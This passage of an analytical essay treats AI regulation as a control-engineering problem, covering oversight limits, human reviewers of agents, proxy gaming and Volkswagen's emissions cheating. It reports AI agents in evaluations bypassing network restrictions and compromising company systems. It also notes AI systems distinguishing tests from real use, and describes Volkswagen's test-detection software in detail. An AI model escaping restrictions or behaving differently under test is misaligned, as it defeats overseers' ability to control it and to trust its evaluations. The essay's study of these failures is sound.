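But richer models behave similarly. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes simulations of 240 agents under an institution that reacts to old information. Delay alone destabilised an otherwise stable population. Softer responses let the population tolerate more delay but did not remove the weakness. Adding a regulator that received the same outdated signal turned runaway growth into limited swings but did not restore full stability. The simulated agents are far simpler than companies.

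### Slow laws and fast releases

The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rules are written for conditions that no longer exist by the time the rules take effect. Most of the experts surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, expected AI development to outpace governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade.

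The upper limit on k in the delay equation depends on the number of periods between a reading and the response. A rule that takes two years to make is two releases late if developers release a new model every year, and eight releases late if they release one every quarter. If each correction takes effect once per release, moving from yearly to quarterly releases lowers the limit from 0.618 to about 0.18, even though the legislature works as fast as before.

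An authority that responds slowly and weakly is more likely to leave a large, lasting excess of harm than to cause wild swings. Swings are probably not the main danger for AI law, since legislatures seldom respond hard enough to cause them. Overshooting is easiest to imagine after a scandal, when a severe law might arrive two years later and apply to products that developers have already changed or withdrawn.

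*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the mismatch in speed as an inequality, in which the interval between important changes to deployed systems is shorter than the time needed to assess them and respond. It adds that this does not prove that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may already cover a change and a developer can postpone deployment until a response is ready. The Illinois hiring law, for example, forbids a discriminatory effect whatever the technique, so it will apply to next year's models without amendment, while a rule that names particular techniques goes out of date much faster.

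It also helps to know where delays occur. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) divides the delay in governing AI in robots and other machines into three parts. Observational lag is the time before anyone can reliably see what has changed. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, such as an enforceable duty or a formal review; public statements do not count. Distributive lag is the time before help reaches the workers or regions that lose out.

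Liu's warehouse example shows why the first of these can be long. Robots take over moving goods while the staff go on picking and packing. Everyone still has a job, so the employment statistics do not change even though the work has. A faster legislature would help little, because it would have nothing to respond to. Liu concedes that there is little data on the deployment of such general-purpose robots, so the argument is more about what could happen than what has happened.

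Rosenbacke and colleagues report a measured case of observational lag at a frontier developer. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Staff with full access thus needed about two months to interpret traffic they had already seen, and an outside agency would hardly have been quicker. Rosenbacke and colleagues caution that one incident does not establish a general ratio between building and checking.

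Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish how long every new generation of system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The developer would also commit in advance to what the checkers must finish before the next major step begins. This addresses delay by making the next release wait for the check, so that the check no longer has to catch up. But the developer would at first measure both times itself and, they admit, could influence both figures. Publication alone also wouldn't oblige anyone to wait. A company that did wait could lose ground to competitors, so they think a contract, and eventually a law, has to follow.

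### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that regulation is hard to time well, even for an authority that works quickly. To avoid a technology's bad effects, someone has to know about them while the technology can still be changed, and this is seldom the case. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this to the people and institutions that have by then arranged their affairs around the technology and want it to continue.

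In the lasting-error example, k falls while the authority waits for evidence. A regulator that could once have removed half of the excess in each period may later manage only a tenth, because hospitals, schools and employers have come to depend on the product. With a = 2, the excess then settles at 20 instead of 4.

The dilemma is a tendency and has exceptions. The United States Congress created federal safety standards for cars only in 1966, after cars had shaped American towns for half a century and carmakers had become a powerful industry. Deaths per mile driven have since fallen by about three quarters, partly because of better roads and medical care. Entrenchment evidently did not prevent the adoption of seat belts, though it did make reducing how far people drive much harder. Regulators who act late can often make an entrenched technology safer, even when they have little hope of removing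 it.

Collingridge advised favouring choices that people can correct quickly and cheaply if they prove mistaken. A city that tries out a benefits-screening system in one office for a year, while keeping the old procedure running, can return to that procedure. If it dismisses its caseworkers and lets the old records lapse, it will learn just as much about the software but be able to do much less about any problems it finds.

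### Acting in advance

A miller who opens the steam valve a moment before starting the second pair of stones is using feedforward. This means measuring important disturbances and correcting for them before they upset the process, according to a control-engineering course at UC Santa Barbara. According to the same course, feedforward is meant to make up for weaknesses of feedback, which makes no use of predictions, may work badly with long delays, and is impossible where nobody can measure the result while the process is running. In regulation, feedforward includes testing a product before sale, licensing a firm before it operates and requiring safeguards before a system goes into use.

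In course notes on control, Lessard presents feedforward as one cure for the lasting error, though one with serious drawbacks. It is only as good as the forecast behind it. In the example where a = 2 and k = 0.5, a regulator that correctly foresees the new harm and removes 2 in advance in every period has no excess. If it foresees only 1.5, feedback deals with the remaining 0.5 and the excess settles at 1, far better than the 4 it would reach without a forecast. But if it expects 5 and removes that much, x settles at −6, further from the target than with no forecast. Feedforward also requires knowing what will disturb the system and by how much, whereas the governor works without this information. Such knowledge is scarce for a new model whose own developer cannot fully predict its behaviour, so most sensible schemes combine an imperfect forecast with later correction.

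Later correction works only when the harm can still be repaired. In each equation, the regulator can make up for one bad period in the next, and many harms from AI are roughly like that. An employer, for example, can reconsider a rejected applicant or pay compensation. But nobody can retrieve a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them, or bring back someone who has died. For such harms, k is zero from the first error onwards, however accurate the measurements and however prompt the agency. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues similarly that whole societies may end up on paths that small adjustments cannot undo. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it before the point of no return.

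Feedback can still help if regulators respond to warning signs, since they cannot learn from a series of catastrophes. A regulator can count how often agents escape from a test environment and require stronger barriers when the count rises. It can also set its response in advance, as stock exchanges do when they choose the price fall at which trading will halt. This approach relies on small failures coming before the large one and resembling it. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI doubted this after the OpenAI incident, warning that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people could stop more capable ones.

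An authority must then rely on forecasts that it cannot check against experience, and some will be wrong. If it delays a harmless model for three months, the developer loses revenue and users go without the product, but both can largely recover. They cannot recover in the same way if it approves a model that helps someone start an epidemic. It is therefore reasonable to demand much stronger evidence of safety before an irreversible step than before an employer starts using a hiring model.

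## What a controller must be able to see and do

Whether it relies on feedback or forecasts, a controller must be able to tell roughly what is happening and have a response that helps. A steam-engine governor measures only speed and responds only by moving a valve. An agency that oversees AI may have little more than complaint figures and the power to impose fines, even though AI systems can go wrong in thousands of ways. Between the 1950s and 1970, researchers in engineering and cybernetics proved exact results about how much a controller must be able to see and do. Writers on AI agents often cite these results, sometimes without the conditions under which they hold.

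### Requisite variety

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described control as a game. A disturbance arrives, the controller sees which one it is and picks a response, and a fixed table gives the outcome. Good control means few different outcomes, because a well-controlled thing stays much the same whatever happens around it. Here is a table with six disturbances and two responses:

| Disturbance | Response A | Response B |
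|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | q |
| 2 | q | p |
| 3 | r | s |
| 4 | s | r |
| 5 | t | u |
| 6 | u | t |

No outcome appears twice in the same column, so each response turns different disturbances into different outcomes. The controller can limit the outcomes to three (p, r and t) by answering odd-numbered disturbances with A and even-numbered ones with B. Three is the fewest possible in any table of this size with this property, because each outcome appears at most once in each of the two columns and so can cover at most two of the six disturbances.

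In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes. Ashby measured variety, the number of different possibilities, in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

With base-2 logarithms, the right-hand side for this table is 2.58 − 1 = 1.58, the logarithm of 3. This is Ashby's law of requisite variety. To reduce the outcomes to one, the controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

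All of this assumes that no column repeats an outcome, and many useful responses break that condition. An off switch turns all six disturbances into the same outcome, a stopped machine, so one response is enough. If each response can turn up to k disturbances into the same outcome, the minimum falls from D/R to D/(kR). *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states that complete control requires a controller with at least as much variety as its environment, but it omits the condition. Taken literally, this requirement would rule out an emergency stop for any machine with more than a handful of faults.

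The law also concerns only the number of different outcomes, not whether they are acceptable. If p, r and t are three delivery times within the promised hour, all of them are acceptable to the company and two responses are enough. If the only acceptable outcome appears nowhere in the table, no choice of responses will produce it. Chin and colleagues list requisite variety among the requirements for control, but how much variety is enough depends on the goal. An agency that wants to keep hiring discrimination below some bound, for example, does not need a separate remedy for every way a model can go wrong.

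A controller's ability to tell disturbances apart matters as much as its range of responses. Suppose it can tell only whether the disturbance is 1 or 2, 3 or 4, or 5 or 6. It has to respond the same way to both members of a pair, and either response then gives two outcomes per pair. All six outcomes remain, as they would if the controller saw nothing. Wang and colleagues apply the same point to AI agents, which need enough internal states to tell situations apart and enough actions to deal with them, and whichever is smaller sets the limit. They add that a large repertoire creates its own difficulty, because something has to choose from it. An agency with forty possible sanctions needs the staff and evidence to decide which one fits.

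### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's theorem, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), is that the simplest of the most successful controllers always gives the same response to a given state of the system. Their "regulator" is any controller, such as an airport's control tower, and not a public agency. The most successful controllers are those that make the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are, and is zero when the same one always occurs.

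The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a most successful controller sometimes answers state 3 with A and sometimes with B, and the two lead to different outcomes. The designer could make it use one response slightly more often and the other slightly less, in whichever direction makes the overall frequencies of the two outcomes more unequal. That would lower the entropy, so the controller was not among the most successful. Therefore, all the responses such a controller uses in the same state must lead to the same outcome, and a simpler controller that always uses one of them does equally well.

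Conant and Ashby call this match between states and responses a model, and conclude that anyone who wants to control a system has to make a model of it. By their definition, the rule "A for odd, B for even" in the table above would count as a model. Most people expect more of a model. A weather model contains quantities that stand for pressure and temperature, and forecasters use it to predict tomorrow's weather, but the odd-even rule can't be used to predict anything. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the researcher John Wentworth describes the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper as possibly the most misleading of any mathematics paper he has come across.

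The theorem does not cover every good controller. Conant and Ashby concede that some equally successful ones are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proposes a replacement theorem under which every good controller has a model. However, that model may be trivial, and it is part of how an observer interprets the controller rather than a property of the controller alone.

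In the good regulator theorem, a regulator is "good" if it makes the outcome predictable, even if the outcome is bad. One example, from the discussion below the blog post *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, is a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F. An agency that bans every model submitted to it would also be a good regulator in this sense.

Another commenter there argues that ordinary thermostats fall outside the theorem because they sense the room's temperature, which is the outcome, and not the weather that disturbs it. The same would apply to Watt's governor. Conant and Ashby thought the theorem covered such devices in a looser sense, but they considered them inferior because an error has to occur before the device can react. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes their reasoning that a controller that held the error at exactly zero would lose the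 information it needs to succeed. Cows avoid this problem by sensing the disturbance itself. When cold air blows past a cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its brain temperature rises without falling first.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a scheme for governing AI agents in companies, cites the theorem as a reason why any oversight system must contain a model of the agents. The theorem does not prove this in the sense the argument needs, though it may be good advice. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) is more careful and applies the theorem only to overseers who can sense, decide and affect what happens next, which excludes an auditor who only looks back. An agency can often govern a hiring model by feeding it test applications and comparing the scores. Wang and colleagues call this the black-box principle, meaning that a controller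 can learn enough by systematically probing a system's inputs and outputs, without knowing anything about its inside. An agency would benefit most from a model, in the ordinary sense, when predicting what a system will do in situations that nobody has tried.

### Observability and controllability

Around 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kalman precisely defined two properties of a system that are useful to a controller. A system is observable if someone can work out its internal state from its inputs and outputs. It is controllable if the available inputs can bring it to any chosen state.

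Imagine a machine with two internal variables, x and y. The operator chooses an input u in each period, and a dial shows x.

next x = 0.5x + u

next y = 0.9y + u

Here y affects neither x nor the dial, so it is unobservable. If two such machines start with the same x, but one has y at 0 and the other at 100, their dials will always agree as long as the operator gives both machines the same inputs. The operator can still change y, and an operator who knew the starting values of x and y could bring them to any values with two well-chosen inputs.

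Now suppose the machine works like this:

next x = 0.5x + y + u

next y = 1.1y

This time the operator can work out y from the dial. If x goes from 10 to 8 without any input, y must have been 3, because x would have halved to 5 and y added the rest. But y is uncontrollable, because it grows by 10 per cent per period and no input affects it. The operator can still bring x to zero and hold it there by setting u to cancel y, as long as the input can be made large enough. If y starts at 3 and the input can be no larger than 20, y exceeds that limit after twenty periods.

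A controller can keep an outcome on target, at least for a time, without being able to change everything inside the system. A variable it cannot observe does no harm as long as nothing anyone cares about depends on it. Either limitation may go unnoticed for years and then matter a great deal.

An agency can see only what a developer files, publishes or shows to inspectors. If a developer uses an unreleased model internally and its required filings would be the same without it, the agency cannot distinguish this developer from one with no such model, however carefully it reads the filings. A duty to report internal use would let the agency tell them apart, but only if the developer reports truthfully. Variables that an agency cannot control are just as common as those it cannot see. An agency in Illinois cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded or slow down a laboratory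 in another country. It can tell employers to test the AI systems they use, which counteracts the effects without addressing their cause.

Under Kalman's formal definitions, a developer's own model is perfectly observable and perfectly controllable, because engineers can read every one of its internal numbers and set each to any value. But those definitions concern the model's internal state, and the developer needs to predict and control its behaviour. Nobody can tell from billions of numbers how the model will handle an unfamiliar request, or work out what values would make it behave as the developer wants.

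Telukunta and colleagues adapt the definitions to agents more practically. They consider an agent observable if a company's evaluations expose the parts of its state in which it might drift from its task. It is controllable if the company can bring it back to safe operation from any condition it might get into, by rewriting its instructions, withdrawing a tool, switching to a fallback or shutting it down. This requirement is weaker than Kalman's, which is reasonable because nobody needs to steer a hiring agent into every possible state.

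Janssen gives an example of unobservability in ordinary record-keeping. Two agents work for the same financial firm, one of which may read confidential documents about a planned deal while the other may send messages to the trading desk. Each action is allowed, but the law forbids passing information from the documents to the traders, and a plain log of actions looks the same whether or not that happened. Making the log longer does not help unless it also records which documents are confidential and where the content of each message came from.

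The same log also would not show whether a person could have stopped the agents, because that depends on who had the authority to step in and how much time they had, neither of which is an action by an agent. Janssen plans to test the argument by giving groups of experts different kinds of record and seeing which questions they can answer, but has not yet reported results. The logic of the argument does not depend on the experiment, but any claim about how often real companies keep such poor records does.

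### What Article 14 requires of an overseer

The usual remedy for a system that nobody fully controls is to have someone watch it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. They judge oversight by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe. On their account, an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough influence to make the action work. These requirements closely resemble observability and controllability.

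Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for recruitment. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

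- understand its capacities and limits and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

A separate article requires the organisations that use the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

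These duties were due to apply from August 2026, a date that Telukunta and colleagues still gave that month. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has since postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices.

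Even then, Article 14 will not cover many agents, because most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not all of them are high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that the Act tacitly assumes a system with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and a known division of labour among the people responsible, and agents strain all of these assumptions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. It concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace.

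### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone.

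The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages. Uber had earlier cut each car's crew from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

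On paper, the driver had everything a controller needs, including a clear windscreen, a steering wheel and a brake. But the driver was not paying attention, after a great deal of driving with no need to intervene. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects such failures with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does on its own, the less practised and aware its operator becomes, so the operator is least prepared when they have to intervene.

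### Can anyone keep up with agents?

People can follow a car as it travels along one road, but agents may work by the hundred and much faster. Suppose a company runs 200 agents, each taking 30 actions an hour, for a total of 6,000 actions an hour. A reviewer who spends half a minute on each action can check 120 an hour, so the company would need 50 reviewers working without a break to check them all.

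Telukunta and colleagues argue from Ashby's law that unaided human oversight fails "mathematically, not managerially". People's capacity is fixed, whereas the variety of a group of agents' possible behaviour multiplies with the number of agents, their tools and the ways they can affect one another. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might interact, and a hundred form 4,950. The easier a company makes it to launch new agents, the sooner its overseers fall behind. Telukunta and colleagues would therefore forbid deployment unless human capacity, multiplied by the gain from tools such as automatic sorting and summaries, at least matches the peak variety of the agents' behaviour.

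The arithmetic about reading speed is hard to dispute, but the appeal to Ashby's law is weaker than it looks. The law limits a controller only to the extent that different disturbances need different responses. Most of what agents do is harmless and needs no response, and a stop button deals with much of the rest. Telukunta and colleagues also have no settled unit for measuring a person's variety or an agent's. Another inequality they offer as a condition for adequate oversight requires the variety of the overseers' responses to be at least as large as the information those responses carry about the agents. Any overseer meets this condition, including one who is asleep, for whom both quantities are zero.

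Janssen uses Ashby's law to argue that a one-off audit cannot be the only form of oversight, because an auditor acts once while agents that choose their own paths keep producing new behaviour. Janssen presents this as an application of the law rather than a proof, which seems right. An auditor in March can learn little about how an agent will treat an odd request in June, but can still confirm that the agent has no access to the payment system, which will remain true in June unless somebody changes it.

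Mitchell and colleagues worry more about how oversight affects the reviewer. People who use agents have to pursue their own task while they approve the agent's steps, check its results and imagine what could go wrong. Many respond by clicking "approve" without reading, which researchers call approval fatigue. Even a diligent reviewer may not learn much, since an agent's written reasoning does not always reflect what drove its actions. Reviewers may also get worse at the job over time, because they no longer do the work that taught them to recognise mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible loop in which developers treat hasty approvals as a sign of success and train the next agent to produce plans that elicit them.

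Some of their evidence is early or consists of users' own reports, and people may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while a person has to authorise an agent's actions in the middle of a plan. This difference is real, but it does not show how quickly skills fade or how far training could preserve them. There is much stronger evidence that reviewers tire and miss things, since researchers have studied this for decades in aviation and industry.

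Reviewers who are blamed for harm they cannot prevent become what critics call a "liability sponge", whose main function is to absorb responsibility that would otherwise fall on the company. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that oversight creates an illusion of human control when it gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. The Tempe driver is only a partial example, because an attentive driver could probably have helped. A clerk who has to approve 6,000 actions an hour could not, and the clerk's signature would not show that anyone had reviewed the actions.

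### Giving the overseer less to do

These critics would all keep human oversight. Their proposals mostly reduce the number of decisions that reach a person, and each proposal creates something new that needs governing.

One option is to limit what the agent can do. A recruitment agent might read and rank applications but have no means of sending a rejection. Nannini and colleagues want such limits to sit outside the model, in the software that grants access to email, files or money, because the model will probably, but not certainly, follow an instruction. In Ashby's terms, this removes rows from the table. The limits make the agent less useful, since somebody else must send the rejections, and busy staff will ask for exceptions. Whoever grants those exceptions has considerable power over what the agent can do, so an auditor should check the list of permissions as well as the agent.

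Suppose limits of this kind make two thirds of the 6,000 hourly actions harmless enough to need no review, leaving 2,000. Automated checks might clear 1,800 of these by testing properties that require no judgement, such as whether a payment matches an invoice. If six of the 2,000 are harmful and the checks catch five, one harmful action an hour goes through without a person seeing it. Stricter checks would catch more but also send reviewers more false alarms.

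Checks that require judgement often use another AI model. If this checker is built on the same model as the agents, it may share their mistakes. It may also work in one place but not in another. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine, which at first lost money. With better models and tools, and a second agent acting as "CEO", the shop did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At *The Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Companies can test a checker by planting known errors, called canaries, to see whether it catches them, but this tests only for errors that somebody has thought of.

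Reviewing related actions together saves more time. If the 200 actions remaining from the original 2,000 fall into 40 groups of five, and a reviewer needs a minute and a half for each group, one person can review them all in an hour. Grouping can also reveal patterns that no single case shows. For example, a reviewer can't detect discrimination from one rejected applicant, but can look for it by comparing rejection rates for different groups of applicants over a month. Gaube and colleagues call this longer view systemic oversight. However, grouping delays review, so the agent may have finished acting by the time the reviewer sees a group. The reviewer also depends on the software that sorts and summarises the cases, so somebody has to check its summaries against the raw records occasionally.

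Delay matters most for acts that nobody can undo. Both Telukunta and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues would have the agent stop and wait for a person before the most consequential steps, such as deleting a database. This puts human attention where a mistake would do the most harm. But somebody has to decide beforehand which steps qualify. A list that includes "delete the archive" may not cover an agent that overwrites the archive one file at a time. Managers who dislike waiting will also want a shorter list.

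The few remaining reviewers also need looking after. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation, regular practice without AI, and planted errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. They admit that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know the company times them may also leave a page open longer without reading more of it.

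An agency therefore has to oversee permission lists, checking software, summaries and tired employees as well as the agents, and it may need private inspectors to help. The chain of checks does not go on for ever, because some of these things are much easier to inspect than an agent. For example, a rule that blocks any payment above €500 can be a few lines of ordinary code, which an inspector can read and test in an afternoon. If a trained model watches another trained model, the inspector has to examine two systems that nobody fully understands. Where a limit can be written as ordinary code, an agency should generally use code rather than a second model, and save human reviewers for the judgements that code cannot make.

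## When the governed system responds to the rule

Watt's governor works partly because a steam engine runs the same way whether or not anyone measures its speed. But companies read the rules that apply to them and often know when an inspector is coming, and some AI systems now show signs of distinguishing tests from ordinary use. An authority that governs by measuring therefore has to check whether its measurements still mean what they did before it made the rule.

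### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

In the 1970s three scholars described how measurement and prediction can fail in this way, and people often confuse their accounts.

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. From 1973 the Bank penalised British banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, because officials treated deposit growth as a guide to spending and inflation. Banks avoided the penalty by guaranteeing their customers' IOUs, which investors then bought directly, so credit kept growing outside the statistics. When the government ended the scheme in June 1980, lending returned to the banks' books and the official measure of money rose by about 5 per cent in July.

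In what is now called Campbell's law, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1976 that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more the people who produce it will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. In Atlanta, where careers depended on school test results, state investigators reported in 2011 that 178 teachers and principals had taken part in cheating, often by correcting pupils' answers. Some pupils then missed extra teaching because their inflated scores showed no need for it.

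The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people act on the policy they expect, so forecasts based on patterns seen under one policy can mislead when the policy changes, even if nobody falsifies the figures. This is known as the Lucas critique. For years, high inflation had gone with low unemployment, but a government that allowed more inflation to create jobs would lose those jobs once workers and firms came to expect the inflation and built it into wages and prices. In 1975 the United States had inflation of about 9 per cent and unemployment of 8.5 per cent, though higher oil prices were partly to blame.

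All three could affect the hiring model that recommended 52 per cent of group A and 28 per cent of group B. Suppose a regulator limits the gap to five percentage points. The employer could add 120 people from group B to the recommended list and interview none of them. Both rates would then be 52 per cent, but the same people would get the jobs. This would be an example of Goodhart's law. If recruiters recorded some applicants under the wrong group, that would be an example of Campbell's law. And if the regulator used last year's applications to forecast the rule's effect, but employers responded to the rule by advertising only in the north of the city, the forecast would fail for the reason Lucas gave.

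Other proxies can be gamed in the same way. A developer can keep its training compute just below a legal threshold, and banks have adjusted their own risk models to reduce the capital they must hold.

These "laws" are only tendencies. Governments have set targets for road deaths for decades, and the number of deaths is still a good measure of road safety because it is hard to hide a body. What matters is how cheaply someone can move the reading without changing the thing it stands for. Suppose a firm can reduce a harm by one unit at cost c, or reduce only the reading by one unit at cost m. If the regulator discovers the deception with probability p and then imposes a penalty F, faking is cheaper whenever

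m + pF < c

In the best-known case of this kind, m was the cost of some software.

### How Volkswagen's cars passed the test

The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tests cars on rollers in a laboratory, where a driver follows a published speed profile second by second. The main test takes about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. Because the profile is fixed and public, any laboratory can repeat the test, and every manufacturer faces the same one. Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* that a manufacturer can also use the profile to build a car that runs differently during the test.

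In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market, where limits on harmful nitrogen oxides (NOx) were tightening. The company later admitted, in a statement of facts agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice, that supervisors had realised they could not meet the limits and still attract enough buyers. Engineers adapted software from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, that recognised the official emissions test. Some of them objected, but at a meeting that November a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

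Contag and colleagues reconstructed the software from its code and from technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. If the engine started within a wide range of temperatures and air pressures, the software assumed that a test was under way. Later versions then compared the distance driven with the time elapsed, using up to seven stored pairs of curves marking bands around known test profiles. A car on the test rollers stayed inside one of these bands, but a car on the road soon left them all, and the software then switched to a mode with weaker pollution controls. The documents called this function the "acoustic condition".

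Around 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it could take for long. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode, and added a check for whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody turns it during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that it was an improvement.

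Honest compliance would have made Volkswagen's cars less convenient in ways that customers notice. The larger engines remove NOx by spraying a urea solution into the exhaust. Using less of the solution in everyday driving let Volkswagen fit a smaller tank, leaving more boot space, and let drivers go further between services.

### Measurement from outside

The evidence against Volkswagen came from engineers at West Virginia University. Working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, they drove three diesel cars around California with portable measuring equipment on board. In laboratory tests on rollers at the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, two of the cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre, under the federal limit of about 0.043. But Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty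 Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, found that on the road the first car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the second 5 to 20 times. The third car mostly met the limit, except on hilly rural roads, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers or allege cheating, and they warned against generalising from three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two cars with high emissions.

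Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory do not prove fraud. The California regulator and the EPA questioned Volkswagen for about eighteen months and ran further tests, while the company offered innocent explanations and supposed fixes. In September 2015 the EPA publicly accused it of cheating. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 American cars had software to cheat emissions tests, and some emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

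Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of earlier settlements of $15.7 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The total is about $34,000 per car. In 1995, General Motors paid an $11 million fine, or about $23 per car, over some 470,000 cars with undisclosed software, and had to recall them.

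Suppose honest compliance costs $1,000 per car (an invented figure) and the software costs almost nothing. At $34,000 per car, the inequality implies that cheating pays only if the chance of getting caught is below about 3 per cent. A fine of $23 per car would not deter anyone even if detection were certain, although the recall and the damage to the firm's reputation might.

### How testing changed

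The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) gives the agency's reasons for missing the fraud. Diesels made up a tiny share of American cars, Volkswagen had broken the law by not disclosing the software it used to cheat, and the EPA checked cars only with the standard tests. Outside experts told the inspectors that there had been no clear warning sign and that they had expected reputational risk to deter fraud. But manufacturers had been evading emissions rules since at least 1973, and Volkswagen had failed to disclose two devices in about 25,000 cars from that model year.

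A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA (2015) warned manufacturers by letter that it might test any vehicle under any conditions a driver could reasonably meet. EPA official Christopher Grundler refused to describe the new tests. "They don't need to know," he said of the carmakers, according to Good Morning America's *EPA expands emissions testing procedures amid VW scandal*. The agency now varies the standard test profiles, adds new ones and measures some cars on the road. In January 2017 it accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal device in diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks.

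The problem was wider in Europe, where diesels that met a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre emitted 700 to 800 on the road, according to the European Commission's *Clean Mobility*. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, and about 90 per cent exceeded the limit, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Many manufacturers had not hidden their devices, but claimed that they fell under a legal exemption for devices that protect the engine from damage. The European Union's Joint Research Centre blames both weak tests and weak enforcement, and notes that the Commission had started preparing road tests before the scandal.

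New car models in Europe have had to pass an emissions test on the road as well as in the laboratory since September 2017. DieselNet's guide to the rules, *EU*, says the road test forced manufacturers to fit more robust emission controls. Since 29 November 2026, new types of car and van must also monitor their own emissions, according to the European Parliament's *Type-approval of motor vehicles and engines with respect to their emissions* (2024). Because this monitoring is continuous, there is no separate test for software to detect. But the manufacturer builds the monitor, so someone has to check the monitor too.

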